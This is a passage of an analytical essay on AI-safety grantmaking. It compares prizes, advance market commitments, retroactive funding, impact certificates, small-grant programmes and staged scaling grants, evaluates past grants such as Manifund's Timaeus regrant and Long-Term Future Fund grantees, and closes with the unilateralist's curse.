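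$5M + $5M + $10M = $20M

*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the roles in such an inspection. An independent, non-governmental auditor starts the inspection and is responsible for it. A rival lab works as the auditor's contractor, providing extra experts, computing power and AI systems. The inspected lab has to agree.

Checking whether an inspection took place is easier than checking whether an AI system is safe, but the organisers will still have to judge how much access the inspectors got and how thoroughly they looked. Otherwise, a rival's engineers could spend an afternoon looking at documents and call that an inspection. Manifund says auditors can ask beforehand whether their plan would be eligible, so the organisers will do some of this judging before the work starts, as a grantmaker would.

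The auditor bears most of the risk, because it could spend a year negotiating and still fail to get the labs' consent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund will consider ordinary grants to prospective auditors, which would reduce this risk but take up some of the evaluator time that a prize is supposed to save. A share of $20 million is a weak incentive for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the prize seems more likely to succeed by paying someone to persuade the labs than by paying the labs themselves.

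### Promising to buy something that doesn't exist yet

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product, or subsidise its buyers, if it meets a specification. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help poor countries buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease. They would top up the price of the first doses of any vaccine that met the standard. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them. Nan Ransohoff, who made the $370 billion estimate of new philanthropic money, launched a similar commitment called Frontier, which plans to buy $925 million of carbon removal by 2030.

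Donors could try the same thing with secure computing clusters or tools for auditing AI models. Suppose a company must earn $3 million on each secure cluster to recover its costs, but AI developers will pay only $1 million. Donors promise to pay the remaining $2 million for each of the first 20 clusters, a commitment of $40 million. If no company builds a cluster that meets the specification, or no developer wants one, the donors spend nothing, and any company that tried bears its own costs.

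The developer's $1 million provides some quality control that a prize lacks, since few companies will pay for equipment they think is useless. But developers may care more about convenience than safety, and donors would be subsidising rich companies that could pay the full price.

Writing the specification is the hardest part. The vaccine donors could use existing clinical trials and medical regulators. For most AI-safety products, donors would have to create the tests as well, years before they knew what the products would look like. This probably takes more expertise than assessing one grant, but a good specification could be used for hundreds of millions of dollars of purchases. Secure hardware seems a better candidate than a tool for detecting deception because outside experts can at least test the hardware by attacking it.

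### Paying for research after it is finished

A donor who can't specify a good result in advance may still recognise one later. Retroactive funding pays for existing work according to its judged value. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) announced at least $200,000 for the year, split about evenly between ordinary grants and retroactive prizes. Its manager, Max Harms, looks for good research published in 2026, and researchers don't have to apply. The fund paid $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, and hopes to give more than $60,000 in December. Excellent work can win more than once, possibly in later years too.

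Harms argues that people can judge finished work more reliably than plans, and that prizes sometimes buy more research per dollar because many people compete for the same money. But researchers competing for a prize work without pay and may never receive any. Harms hopes to avoid this by using grants to start projects and prizes to reward those that turn out well.

The Corrigibility Research Fund's own grant round shows how much work prizes can avoid. More than 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million, and Harms could give only $132,000. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, he describes reading every application and worrying about people who used AI to imitate his views. He then asked Anthropic's model Claude for a second opinion on 93 applications. Their first ratings matched in 73% of cases, but Harms noted that rating every application "Not Promising" would have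 matched his ratings more often than Claude did.

The disagreements were more useful. In about 13% of cases Harms agreed with Claude after another look, more often to drop an applicant he had liked than to reconsider one he had dismissed. The exercise may have improved his choices, but it added about 13 hours to the time he spent reading applications.

With prizes, Harms doesn't have to judge whether an applicant is bluffing, but he must keep up with the field and decide which results matter. Lightcone Infrastructure must approve each award, and Harms can't give one to himself, his family or anyone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. A researcher hoping for a prize still depends heavily on one person's taste, and would be safer if several independent funders paid for the same kind of work.

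Researchers must also trust the funder to have the money later. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work on its basic assumptions about AI. FTX went bankrupt while people were still preparing entries, and Nick Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. He suggested that entrants save their work for Open Philanthropy's contest the following year.

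### How an impact certificate works

Impact certificates are meant to help people who can't afford to work for a prize they may not win. A certificate gives its buyer a share of whatever a project later earns from prizes or retroactive funders. The researcher gets some money early, and the buyer takes on part of the risk.

Manifund tried this with Open Philanthropy's contest, which offered prizes of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. In Manifund's example, an author has a 5% chance of each prize and an 85% chance of nothing. The expected winnings are:

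5% × ($50,000 + $37,500 + $25,000) = $5,625

Manifund suggested that this author value the essay at about $5,000 and start by selling 10% to 20% of it. The table shows what happens if an investor buys 20% for $1,000.

| Result | Investor receives | Investor's gain or loss | Author's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First prize | $10,000 | +$9,000 | $41,000 |
| Second prize | $7,500 | +$6,500 | $31,000 |
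| Third prize | $5,000 | +$4,000 | $21,000 |
| No prize | $0 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |

If the author's odds are right, the investor expects to receive 20% × $5,625 = $1,125, an average profit of $125. In return, the author gets $1,000 whatever the contest's judges decide. Manifund also offered to buy 5% of every good-faith entry for $50, which valued each essay at $1,000. An author who believed the essay was worth $5,625 would have been selling that share for too little, so the offer was in effect a small payment for taking part.

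The same idea can work without a contest if a retroactive funder promises to buy certificates in successful projects. Investors choose which projects to back, and the funder only has to value the results. The difficulty is that the funder must pay far more for a success than it cost. Suppose ten researchers each need $20,000 to build a tool. Investors give them $200,000 in return for 80% of each project, and only one tool turns out to be useful. To break even, the investors need its price P to satisfy:

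80% × P = $200,000, so P = $250,000

The funder would therefore have to pay $250,000 for a tool that cost $20,000 to make. This can be a good deal, because the funder has paid nothing for the nine failures. But if it decides that $40,000 is generous for such a cheap project, the investors get back $32,000 of their $200,000 and are unlikely to try again.

### Why impact certificates remained small

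Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, organised an impact market for small forecasting projects. Austin Chen, who judged the finished work, wrote in *Austin's Scores* that he thought three projects accounted for almost all the value: OPTIC, a forecasting competition for students; Manifolio, a tool for deciding how much to bet; and the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts.

Of the three best projects, only OPTIC had initially looked very promising to Chen. He had thought Manifolio was too geeky to succeed and that the Base Rate Times looked like a scam. A grantmaker with his views might have rejected both, but other people backed them. This is good evidence for letting more people decide, but weaker evidence that a market chooses well, because Chen thought the investors, including himself, were "not very" good at picking winners. He felt that Alexander had picked better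 projects in an earlier round of ordinary grants, though those grants were larger.

Results proved hard to judge. Chen was fairly comfortable ranking the projects, but thought his dollar values could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If he valued a project at $50,000, an equally reasonable judge might have valued it at $25,000 or $100,000. An investor who had paid $40,000 for the whole project would lose $15,000 at the lower valuation and make $60,000 at the higher one, so returns in such a market depend partly on arbitrary differences in judgment.

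Chen also found that a project's costs influenced his estimates of its value, as is natural when judging a blog post or a piece of software. This undermines the market because investors can recover their losses on failures only if the judge ignores what the successes cost, as the ten-tool example shows.

Legal limits probably reduced demand as well. Only accredited investors, whom US law treats as wealthy or expert enough to take the risk, could buy certificates on Manifund's market for the essay contest. This excluded many junior researchers who might have known which of their friends' projects were good. Sellers had trouble too, and Chen regretted not giving them better guidance on how much of a project to keep and what it might be worth.

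The biggest obstacle to impact certificates is probably the lack of a funder that reliably pays large sums for success. Without one, a certificate is a share of money that may never be paid. The Corrigibility Research Fund says it would love to see researchers and investors form such partnerships, but its prizes are too small to support many. A donor who already trusts someone to spot good projects can more simply give that person a regranting budget.

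### BlueDot's 1,276 grants

A funder can also save time on each decision by keeping grants small. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. Coefficient listed 232 AI-safety grants for 2025, so BlueDot made more than five times as many with about 2% as much money. The table uses figures from Manifund.

| Programme | Usual size | Application | Decision | Grants made | Total | Average |
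| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 15 minutes | 5 days | 1,181 | $3.50M | $3,000 |
| Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45 minutes | 12 days | 95 | $5.65M | $59,000 |
| Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 45 minutes | About 4 weeks | no figure | no figure | no figure |

BlueDot's Rapid Grants pay for small projects, events and travel. In the second half of October, BlueDot made about six a day. Manifund counts only one full-time equivalent working on BlueDot's grants, which looks too low if that person also reads the unsuccessful applications. Nobody can investigate a $3,000 grant as thoroughly as Coefficient investigates a $3 million one, and trying would be wasteful. If one $3,000 grant in five achieves nothing, BlueDot loses about $600 per grant on average. An hour spent checking references might cost much of that in staff time.

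This argument is weaker for career grants. Someone who leaves a job on a $59,000 grant and can't find work in AI safety a year later has lost more than BlueDot has, so BlueDot's staff still have to judge whether the person is likely to succeed, and they take longer to decide. In September Coefficient gave BlueDot its career-transition programme and a grant to support it, so Coefficient's staff no longer need to assess those applications.

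BlueDot's rapid grants are more useful for finding people early and leaving full-time grantmakers with fewer small decisions than for distributing large sums. Giving away $100 million would take about 34,000 grants of their average size, so they can't absorb much of the coming money by themselves. BlueDot's Seed Grants programme also introduces recipients to larger funders, including Coefficient and Longview.

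### grantmaking.ai's public round

BlueDot's staff make its grant decisions, whereas grantmaking.ai tried to make the whole process public. Its launch post, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, proposed a database where anyone could read about AI-safety projects, see reviewers' opinions and find out who still needed money. To test it, the donor Anton Makiievskyi supplied $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, amounts that large funders often consider too small to be worth their time.

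According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the reviewers were Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, all former Manifund regrantors. People who applied by 13 July were to get a decision by 28 July. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to regrant, so that strangers could earn a budget by showing good judgement in public.

The round finished in July, as planned. Of the 581 applications, the organisers screened out 143 and three reviewers endorsed 91, but the $1 million available funded only 33. Funding the other 58 endorsed projects at the average grant size of $30,303 would have taken about $1.8 million more. An endorsement may not have meant that a reviewer would fund the project ahead of everything else, but the round seems to have been short of money as well as time.

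The process was quick partly because the reviewers could reject most applications without a long investigation. Splitting all 581 equally and spending half an hour on each would have taken each reviewer about 97 hours. Screening reduced that time, but it also meant some applicants depended on a very brief first impression. The donor carried the financial risk, and applicants also risked having their plans and any criticism online.

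The launch discussion also covered the risks that poor reviews could lead donors to harmful projects and that public endorsements could turn the round into a popularity contest. The team considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other to stop them following the first opinion, but didn't in this round. It originally hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the test went well. In its retrospective, published on 14 August, the team mentioned "many ideas for the future" but said that plans would take time to settle. By November it had not announced a second round.

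### Grants that grow to $100 million

Small grants save time on each decision, but a funder expecting billions of dollars also needs to make some very large ones. A researcher at Apollo Research has proposed "automated AI safety scaling grants" for projects that could produce safety research mainly by spending on computing power and AI labour. The funder and the project would agree in advance on what evidence would justify each larger payment.

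| Stage | Computing and AI labour | Staff and other costs | Total | What the project must show next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First grant | $3M | $2M | $5M | Results improve as spending rises |
| Second grant | $10M | $4M | $14M | The improvement continues at a larger scale |
| Third grant | $100M | $8M | $108M | Other developers can use the method |

A project might use AI systems to invent ways for a model to misbehave, then train a monitor to catch them. Its staff would track whether some measure of safety, such as how many kinds of serious misbehaviour the monitor detected, improved as they spent more. If it kept improving, the next grant could follow within months. Recipients would have to publish enough detail for others to use the work.

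Suppose a funder starts ten such projects, two pass the first test and one passes the second. The funder would spend:

(10 × $5M) + (2 × $14M) + (1 × $108M) = $186M

The funder would make 13 funding decisions, averaging about $14 million each, and $127 million of the total would go to the project that passed both tests. Few other methods could move so much money with so little staff time. The funder would bear nearly all the risk, but would lose only $5 million on a project that failed the first test.

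As with prizes, the plan depends on whether the measure tracks real safety. A project with $10 million of automated labour can find thousands of trivial failures and produce an excellent curve. According to the proposal, Goodhart's law may defeat many of these measures, and this would be a reason to stop funding a project once it happens. To detect this before paying the $108 million, the funder would need experts to examine a sample of the results, look for kinds of misbehaviour the project had missed, and decide whether the agreed test still measured safety.

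Apollo is developing a monitoring product, and the proposal lists monitoring and control as the most obvious areas for such grants. The proposal's author therefore has relevant experience, but Apollo also has an interest in the outcome. A funder trying the scheme would do well to have someone outside the project choose the test and keep part of it secret, so that the project team can't train its system to pass.

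## How well past grants have turned out

A staged grant forces the funder to look at results before paying again. Few AI-safety funders have systematically reviewed their ordinary grants, so people who disagree about which method picks the best projects mostly argue from success stories. Manifund, which has the boldest of these stories, told donors in its 2026 appeal that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", reasoning that a few grants do most of the good. Its main example is a $143,000 grant that it thinks was already worth all the money its regrantors have ever given away.

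### How $143,000 became $7.6 million

One grant went to Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In summer 2023 its founder, Jesse Hoogland, sought funding for a six-month project to find out whether this approach was worth pursuing. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023) reports that the regrantor Rachel Weinberg offered 10% matching to encourage others, and Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, took up the offer. Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch also contributed. In June 2026 Timaeus announced a merger with researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute to form a nonprofit called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

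Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these grants as if they were investments in a start-up:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all its funders in 2023.
2. Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution's grant, and 20% × $160 million = $32 million.
3. The 2023 money therefore grew by a factor of $32 million / $599,700 = 53.
4. The regrantors' part of it is now worth 53 × $143,000 = $7.6 million.

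Manifund's regrantors had given away $5.2 million in total, so by this estimate their grants would have been worth more than they cost even if the rest of the money had been wasted.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on several choices. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its imaginary shares every year. A start-up that does this creates new shares each time, which shrinks its early investors' stakes. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself each year, the 2023 investors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of their original stake after the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Manifund leaves out this dilution, and including it roughly halves the return.

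According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs.

Manifund's 20% is a deliberately cautious guess. Resolution named seven people as its founding team, four of them from Timaeus, and Manifund thought an even split looked about right. But Coefficient Giving described the grantee as a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Coefficient might have given Timaeus far less without Irving.

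| Version of the calculation | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifund's own | 53 | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets half the credit | 133 | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 | $3.8M |
| Only the $108M base counts | 36 | $5.15M |
| Timaeus sells 20% of itself every year | 27 | $3.9M |
| Base only, 10% credit and yearly share sales | 9 | $1.3M |

Even the lowest figure would be an excellent return on $143,000. But the claim that one grant repaid the whole programme fails if only the base grant is counted, because the value then falls just below $5.2 million.

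### What a later grant measures

An investor who pays a high price for shares expects to sell them for more, so the price is an estimate of what the company is worth, but Coefficient's $160 million is the cost of research that Resolution hasn't done yet. If Resolution could do the same research for $80 million, donors would be better off, but Manifund's multiple would fall by half. The measure also favours expensive work. A policy group with a budget of $500,000 a year would not show a return this large even if it persuaded a government to adopt a good law.

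A very large grant is still some evidence that the first funders chose well, because Coefficient's staff know the field and thought the team could use the money. But it is evidence of what the staff expect rather than of research results. Coefficient took six weeks from the first conversation to confirming the grant, and Resolution describes its research as a set of bets, all of which could fail. The regrant will show a 53-fold return even if they all do.

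Looking at the research gives a more mixed picture. Richardson, who reviewed Manifund's regrants in 2025, thought the first grant had achieved its purpose, since Timaeus had published numerous papers and shown that its approach was worth pursuing. Richardson also admitted to having only a shallow understanding of the subject. In 2024 Timaeus came back to Manifund and asked for $670,000 for four more projects. It received $80,680. In a final update in August 2026, on the page for Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Hoogland reported what had happened to them:

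- Work on a new kind of safety test fed into a later paper, but Timaeus never published the original project.
- Timaeus did not build its planned detector for hidden backdoors in AI models. Someone else independently completed a similar project.
- Work on deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' goals) led to a position paper, and related research continues.
- Timaeus dropped a project on getting around models' safety training with very long prompts, though it studied related questions elsewhere.

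Hoogland explained that the money covered only part of the plan and that priorities changed as the research went on, which is normal. A reviewer who compared the results with the proposal would probably call this grant a partial success. Manifund's method would also assign it a large return, because the money went to the same organisation before the same merger.

### Would another funder have paid?

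A donor, unlike an investor who earns a return by owning shares, usually wants to know what would have happened without the grant. The evidence on this is unusually good for Timaeus. Timaeus disclosed in its original Manifund proposal that it had already sent similar but broader requests to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both approved funding. In its results for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $29,400 for Timaeus from Lightspeed and $426,000 from its own round, together more than three times what the regrantors gave.

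Richardson concluded that Timaeus would probably have received this money anyway, but that the regrant let it start several months sooner and with more security. Hoogland agreed that it started months sooner, and was also "pretty sure" that having well-known public backers helped with later fundraising. Manifund (2025) also thinks that early comments from Hubinger and Kidd helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But the fund's S-process gives a project less when it already has money, so without the regrant the fund might have covered some of the gap itself.

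The value of the regrant can be written as

value = p × V + (1 − p) × d × V

where V is the value of everything Timaeus led to, p is the chance that it would never have got going without the regrant, and d is the share of the value lost by starting late. Suppose the delay would have been three months. Timaeus worked for about 34 months before the merger, so d might be 3/34, or 9%. Keeping Manifund's $32 million for V, doubtful as it is, gives the following results.

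| Chance that Timaeus would never have got going | Value of the regrant |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | $3.4M |
| 10% | $5.7M |
| 30% | $11.6M |

Whether the grant justified the programme's cost therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Manifund would probably object that 9% is too low for three months. It cites a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when AI research becomes fully automated, so small delays matter a great deal. But three months at that point may be worth much more than three months in the autumn of 2023, when Timaeus was still testing whether its idea worked.

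Crediting each funder with only the difference its grant made can give too little or too much total credit when a project has several funders. Suppose a project would do 100 units of good and either of two funders would pay for all of it. Neither makes a difference, because the other would have paid, so their credit adds up to zero. If the project needs money from both, each can truthfully claim all 100 units, and their credit adds up to 200. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each funder adds over every order in which they could have arrived. It gives each funder 50 in both cases. Manifund's method of dividing credit by dollars also adds up to 100%, but it doesn't account for who was necessary or who came first.

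Strict counterfactual accounting also gives funders a reason to wait and see whether others will support a project, since they get credit only if nobody else would. One reader of Manifund's post proposed that a large funder repay any small funder that had backed the same project earlier, which would reward the small funder for predicting the large funder's choices. Speculation grants already work roughly like this.

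### One winner from 201 projects

Manifund wrote that the grant could be the best AI-safety grant of 2023 by its measure. It chose this example from 201 projects after seeing how they had turned out. This is a fair way to judge whether the programme was worth the money, because one great success can justify all the spending, as it can for a venture fund. But the example is much weaker evidence that regrantors choose well.

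Suppose one project in 200 becomes a success on this scale, and a funder picks projects by drawing names from a hat. The chance that a set of 201 projects includes at least one such success is

1 − (199/200)^201 = 63%

So a programme with no skill at all would have a story like this more often than not. (The one in 200 is invented, but a somewhat different figure wouldn't change the point.)

Timaeus's success also doesn't show that regranting picks better projects than other funding methods, because the S-process and Lightspeed picked Timaeus in the same year. Manifund calculates that their $455,400 is now worth about $24 million. Regrantors didn't have to seek the project out either, since Hoogland had posted it through Manifund's open call. Their advantage was speed, helped by Hubinger's knowledge of the founder.

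### Manifund's other successes

Manifund asked Claude to rank its past regrants and featured six success stories, including Timaeus. The table lists the other five and their funders.

| Recipient | Regrants | What followed | Other funders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robert Long, AI-consciousness researcher | $7,200 in 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which tested Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare | Macroscopic and Longview, later; over $2M raised |
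| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000 in 2023 | Widely used tools for studying the inside of AI models | Several, mostly later |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 in 2024 | A standard test of whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge | No figure |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | $38,000 in 2023–24 | Grew from a part-time project to five full-time staff | Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient, later |
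| Apollo Research | $335,000 in 2023 | Early tests for scheming; about 40 staff | $2M from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, earlier |

Long's grant is the most likely to have changed what happened. He was unsure whether to ask an AI lab for a desk and access to its models, and Joel Becker paid for five weeks of work that Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Long might still have founded Eleos a year later without it, but $7,200 was very little to risk on the chance that he wouldn't have. ChinaTalk is another good example. It had been running on $35,000 a year with no outside funding, and Becker argued that philanthropists avoided China for political reasons and because they didn't understand it. By 2025 its audience had roughly doubled to 51,000 subscribers, and it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media did.

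The $2,500 was Neuronpedia's first funding. Bloom had already spent six months as an independent researcher, and another funder had probably noticed him too, since Lightspeed's 2023 list includes $52,000 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study", apparently his. The WMDP money paid consultants to help write roughly 3,600 questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It came from one regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, who was closely involved in the work, so a donor could have had much the same effect by giving directly to his organisation.

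Manifund finds Apollo the least exciting, because larger funders backed it first. It estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. This estimate is closer to a real share price than the Timaeus calculation, since investors bought part of a company, but they may have paid for Apollo's expected profits rather than its contribution to safety.

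The six stories account for about $740,000, or 15% of the money Manifund's regrantors have given away. Manifund has published much less about what came of the other 85%. Richardson's 2025 review is the main exception, since it discussed three favourite regrants and three that seemed a poor fit for the programme. The favourites, which included Timaeus and ChinaTalk, received about $189,000. The poor fits received $550,000:

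- $200,000 went to Epoch AI for a new benchmark. The details were confidential, and Richardson worried that it might help companies build more powerful models.
- $250,000 went to an AI-safety publication run by Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks was the regrantor.
- $100,000 went to SaferAI, a French policy group that might have been growing faster than its leaders could manage.

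Manifund's co-founder stressed that these weren't necessarily bad grants. SaferAI, for example, couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, so a regrantor had good reason to fund it. Richardson mostly asked whether regranting was the right way to fund each project, and described the conclusions as low-confidence. The review is useful because it includes disappointments, but six hand-picked grants can't show how often regrantors succeed.

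### What became of 23 Long-Term Future Fund grants

The most systematic study of this kind, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covers grants made by a committee. It examines the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, when the committee had begun to back more speculative projects. At least two years had passed by the time of the study, so most grantees had had time to produce something. Sempere rated 23 grants and left out the other five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

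| Result | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, but they received 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, though it might be about right for a fund that takes risks on purpose. The uncertainty is large because the six grants with little information received more money than any other group. The share of grants that succeeded would be 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded.

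Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and deliberately limited the time spent. This method favours people who publish. Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who seemed to have done nothing and found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who had done similar work before their grant did noticeably better. A funder could use this finding to pick safer projects, but it would then turn away more beginners.

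One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere calculated that the fund had paid a few cents per view, but noted that it couldn't take all the credit because Miles also had income from viewers. It was also unclear how many viewers went on to become researchers or donors, so even for a clear success, Sempere could only guess at the value.

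The ratings also depend on what the rater expected. A fund that pays for predictable projects would have few failures and might look better than a riskier one that does more good. Because Sempere had no comparable group of rejected applicants, the study can't show how many of the 11 successes needed the money.

Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done such a study. One reason may be that grantees dislike being evaluated. Sempere shared the individual ratings with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them, because a bad rating could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk, and a mistaken one would be unfair.

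### Astral Codex Ten's follow-ups

Scott Alexander has done more public follow-up on his grants than most funders. He runs ACX Grants through his blog to support charitable and scientific projects on subjects from AI policy to antibiotics. He funded the first group in late 2021 and the second in early 2024, for about $3 million in total. A third round in 2025 drew 654 applications and funded 42 (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025).

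After the first year, Alexander asked grantees to rate their own progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning "about as well as expected". Astral Codex Ten's *ACX grants project updates* published these scores with short summaries. One grantee, who was studying how seven natural antibiotics work, gave an 8. The later *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers the first group after three years and the second after one. Many grantees hadn't replied to Alexander's request for an update, and some said it had gone to their spam folder. The antibiotics project had no new update.

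These follow-ups cover far more projects than Manifund's success stories, and readers can see which grantees didn't answer. But grantees judge their own results against their own expectations, and those whose projects collapsed may be less likely to reply.

Some of the results would be hard to score. One of the first grants helped a lobbyist explore AI policy work in Australia. After some changes, the project became Good Ancestors, which Alexander now considers one of the country's most influential AI-safety organisations. Another grantee ran for office and lost, but later moved into AI safety and got a job at a respected think tank. That grant may still have been a good one if it helped a capable person into the field. A reviewer has to decide whether to count that, and whether the person would have entered the field anyway.

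A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested asking rejected applicants whether they had made progress without the money. The 2025 round alone had 612 rejected applicants. Alexander would learn from their answers which good projects he had missed and how often people manage without a grant.

### Why twenty grants are too few

One of Alexander's grantees lobbies for a tax credit for people who donate a kidney, which supporters estimate could save 100,000 lives in ten years. By late 2025 the bill had 29 cosponsors in Congress, and prediction markets gave it a 25% chance of passing that year. If the campaign gets it passed, the grant could easily outweigh everything else Alexander has funded; otherwise it may have achieved very little. His record as a grantmaker could therefore depend on one vote, which would be almost no evidence of how well he chose the other projects.

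Statisticians call results like these heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up most of the total. Heavy-tailed results make it very hard to compare funders. Suppose Ana and Ben each make 20 grants. Each of Ana's grants has a 2% chance of becoming a huge success, each of Ben's has a 1% chance, and grants that don't become huge successes do little. Ana is twice as good, but most likely neither will have a huge success.

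| After 20 grants each | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Ana has more huge successes | 28% |
| They have the same number, usually none | 59% |
| Ben has more | 13% |

A donor would need to see about 2,300 grants from each funder to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. Manifund's regrantors have made 331 grants in total, and the Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 in nine years. Real differences between funders may be larger, but a donor who moves money to last year's most successful regrantor is probably rewarding luck in large part.

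The same problem affects the comparison between methods. If Hubinger had been away in August 2023, Manifund might not have its best example, even though its other regrantors' judgement would have been the same.

### A comparison that would help

Funders could learn more by measuring results that are common enough to count, such as whether the grantee finished the work, whether anyone outside the project has used it, and whether an expert who now knows the outcome would fund it again. A few hundred grants may be enough to show large differences on these measures. But a grantmaking method could score well on all of them and still miss the rare projects that matter most.

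The best comparison group is applicants who nearly got the money. The Long-Term Future Fund probably has the records to build one. Bergal and colleagues reported that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund paid 327 grants and accepted half of the applications that passed its first screening, so it must have rejected roughly as many after a proper look. The fund's higher threshold from the summer of 2023 makes the comparison easier, because applications that scored about 2.7 passed in June but failed in August for reasons unrelated to their quality. More than three years have passed, so someone could now find both sets of applicants and compare them. (The fund's earlier increase, in November 2022, would be a worse test because FTX collapsed in the same month and many applicants lost other funding.)

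The grantmaking.ai round offers another chance to compare funded and unfunded projects, since most of the 91 projects its reviewers endorsed got no money. In 2028 someone could give experts short accounts of what all 91 had done, with the names removed, and ask them to score each project without knowing whether it had received money. The experts would recognise a few famous projects and should say so. Even if 60% of the funded projects had been completed, against 45% of the others, the groups are so small that the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 21 points. Funders would need to combine several rounds to tell whether the grants had helped, and to check whether the unfunded projects had found money elsewhere.

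To compare methods, funders could give the same 300 applications to a full-time team, a committee, an S-process panel and a group of regrantors, and ask each to name the 50 it would fund. The blind experts would concentrate on projects that only one group chose, since those that every group chose can't show which method is better. This would still put regrantors at a disadvantage, because they are supposed to find people who never apply. Each regrantor could therefore also bring in a few projects from outside the pool, and the organisers could check whether other funders had already heard of those projects.

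Unless someone funds the disputed projects, the experts will have no results to score. Funders could choose among the projects by lottery, then follow both the funded and unfunded ones for three years. Comparing the two groups would also show how much difference the money made. The assessment would take fairly little work. Reviewing 600 past projects for three hours each would come to about 1,800 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

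## Who can stop a bad grant: independent decisions and vetoes

Choosing disputed projects by lottery makes sense when a failure would only waste money. It would be reckless if one of the projects might publish a method for making a virus more dangerous. Regranting carries some of the same risk, because a project that nineteen regrantors have turned down can still go ahead if the twentieth funds it.

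### The most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people who can each take the same action. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the action's value with some random error. A harmful action still happens if one person overestimates its value badly enough, even if nobody is optimistic by nature. The outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group, which tends to rise as the group grows. Auction winners often overpay for a similar reason, and Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points to what the other bidders thought the item was worth.

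One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done it earlier but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N people has an independent chance p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them approves it is

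1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose 20 regrantors independently consider a bad project, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly funding it. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. With 40 regrantors, about as many as hold budgets for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants, it is 87%. These figures assume that everyone considers the project, so they are too high for one that only two or three regrantors have heard of. They are more accurate when an applicant keeps asking until someone agrees.

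### A veto makes the opposite mistake

A programme could prevent bad grants by requiring every reviewer to agree, but it would then lose good projects. Suppose five reviewers must all approve, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. All five would approve a good project with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the programme would reject about two-thirds of good projects.

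Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

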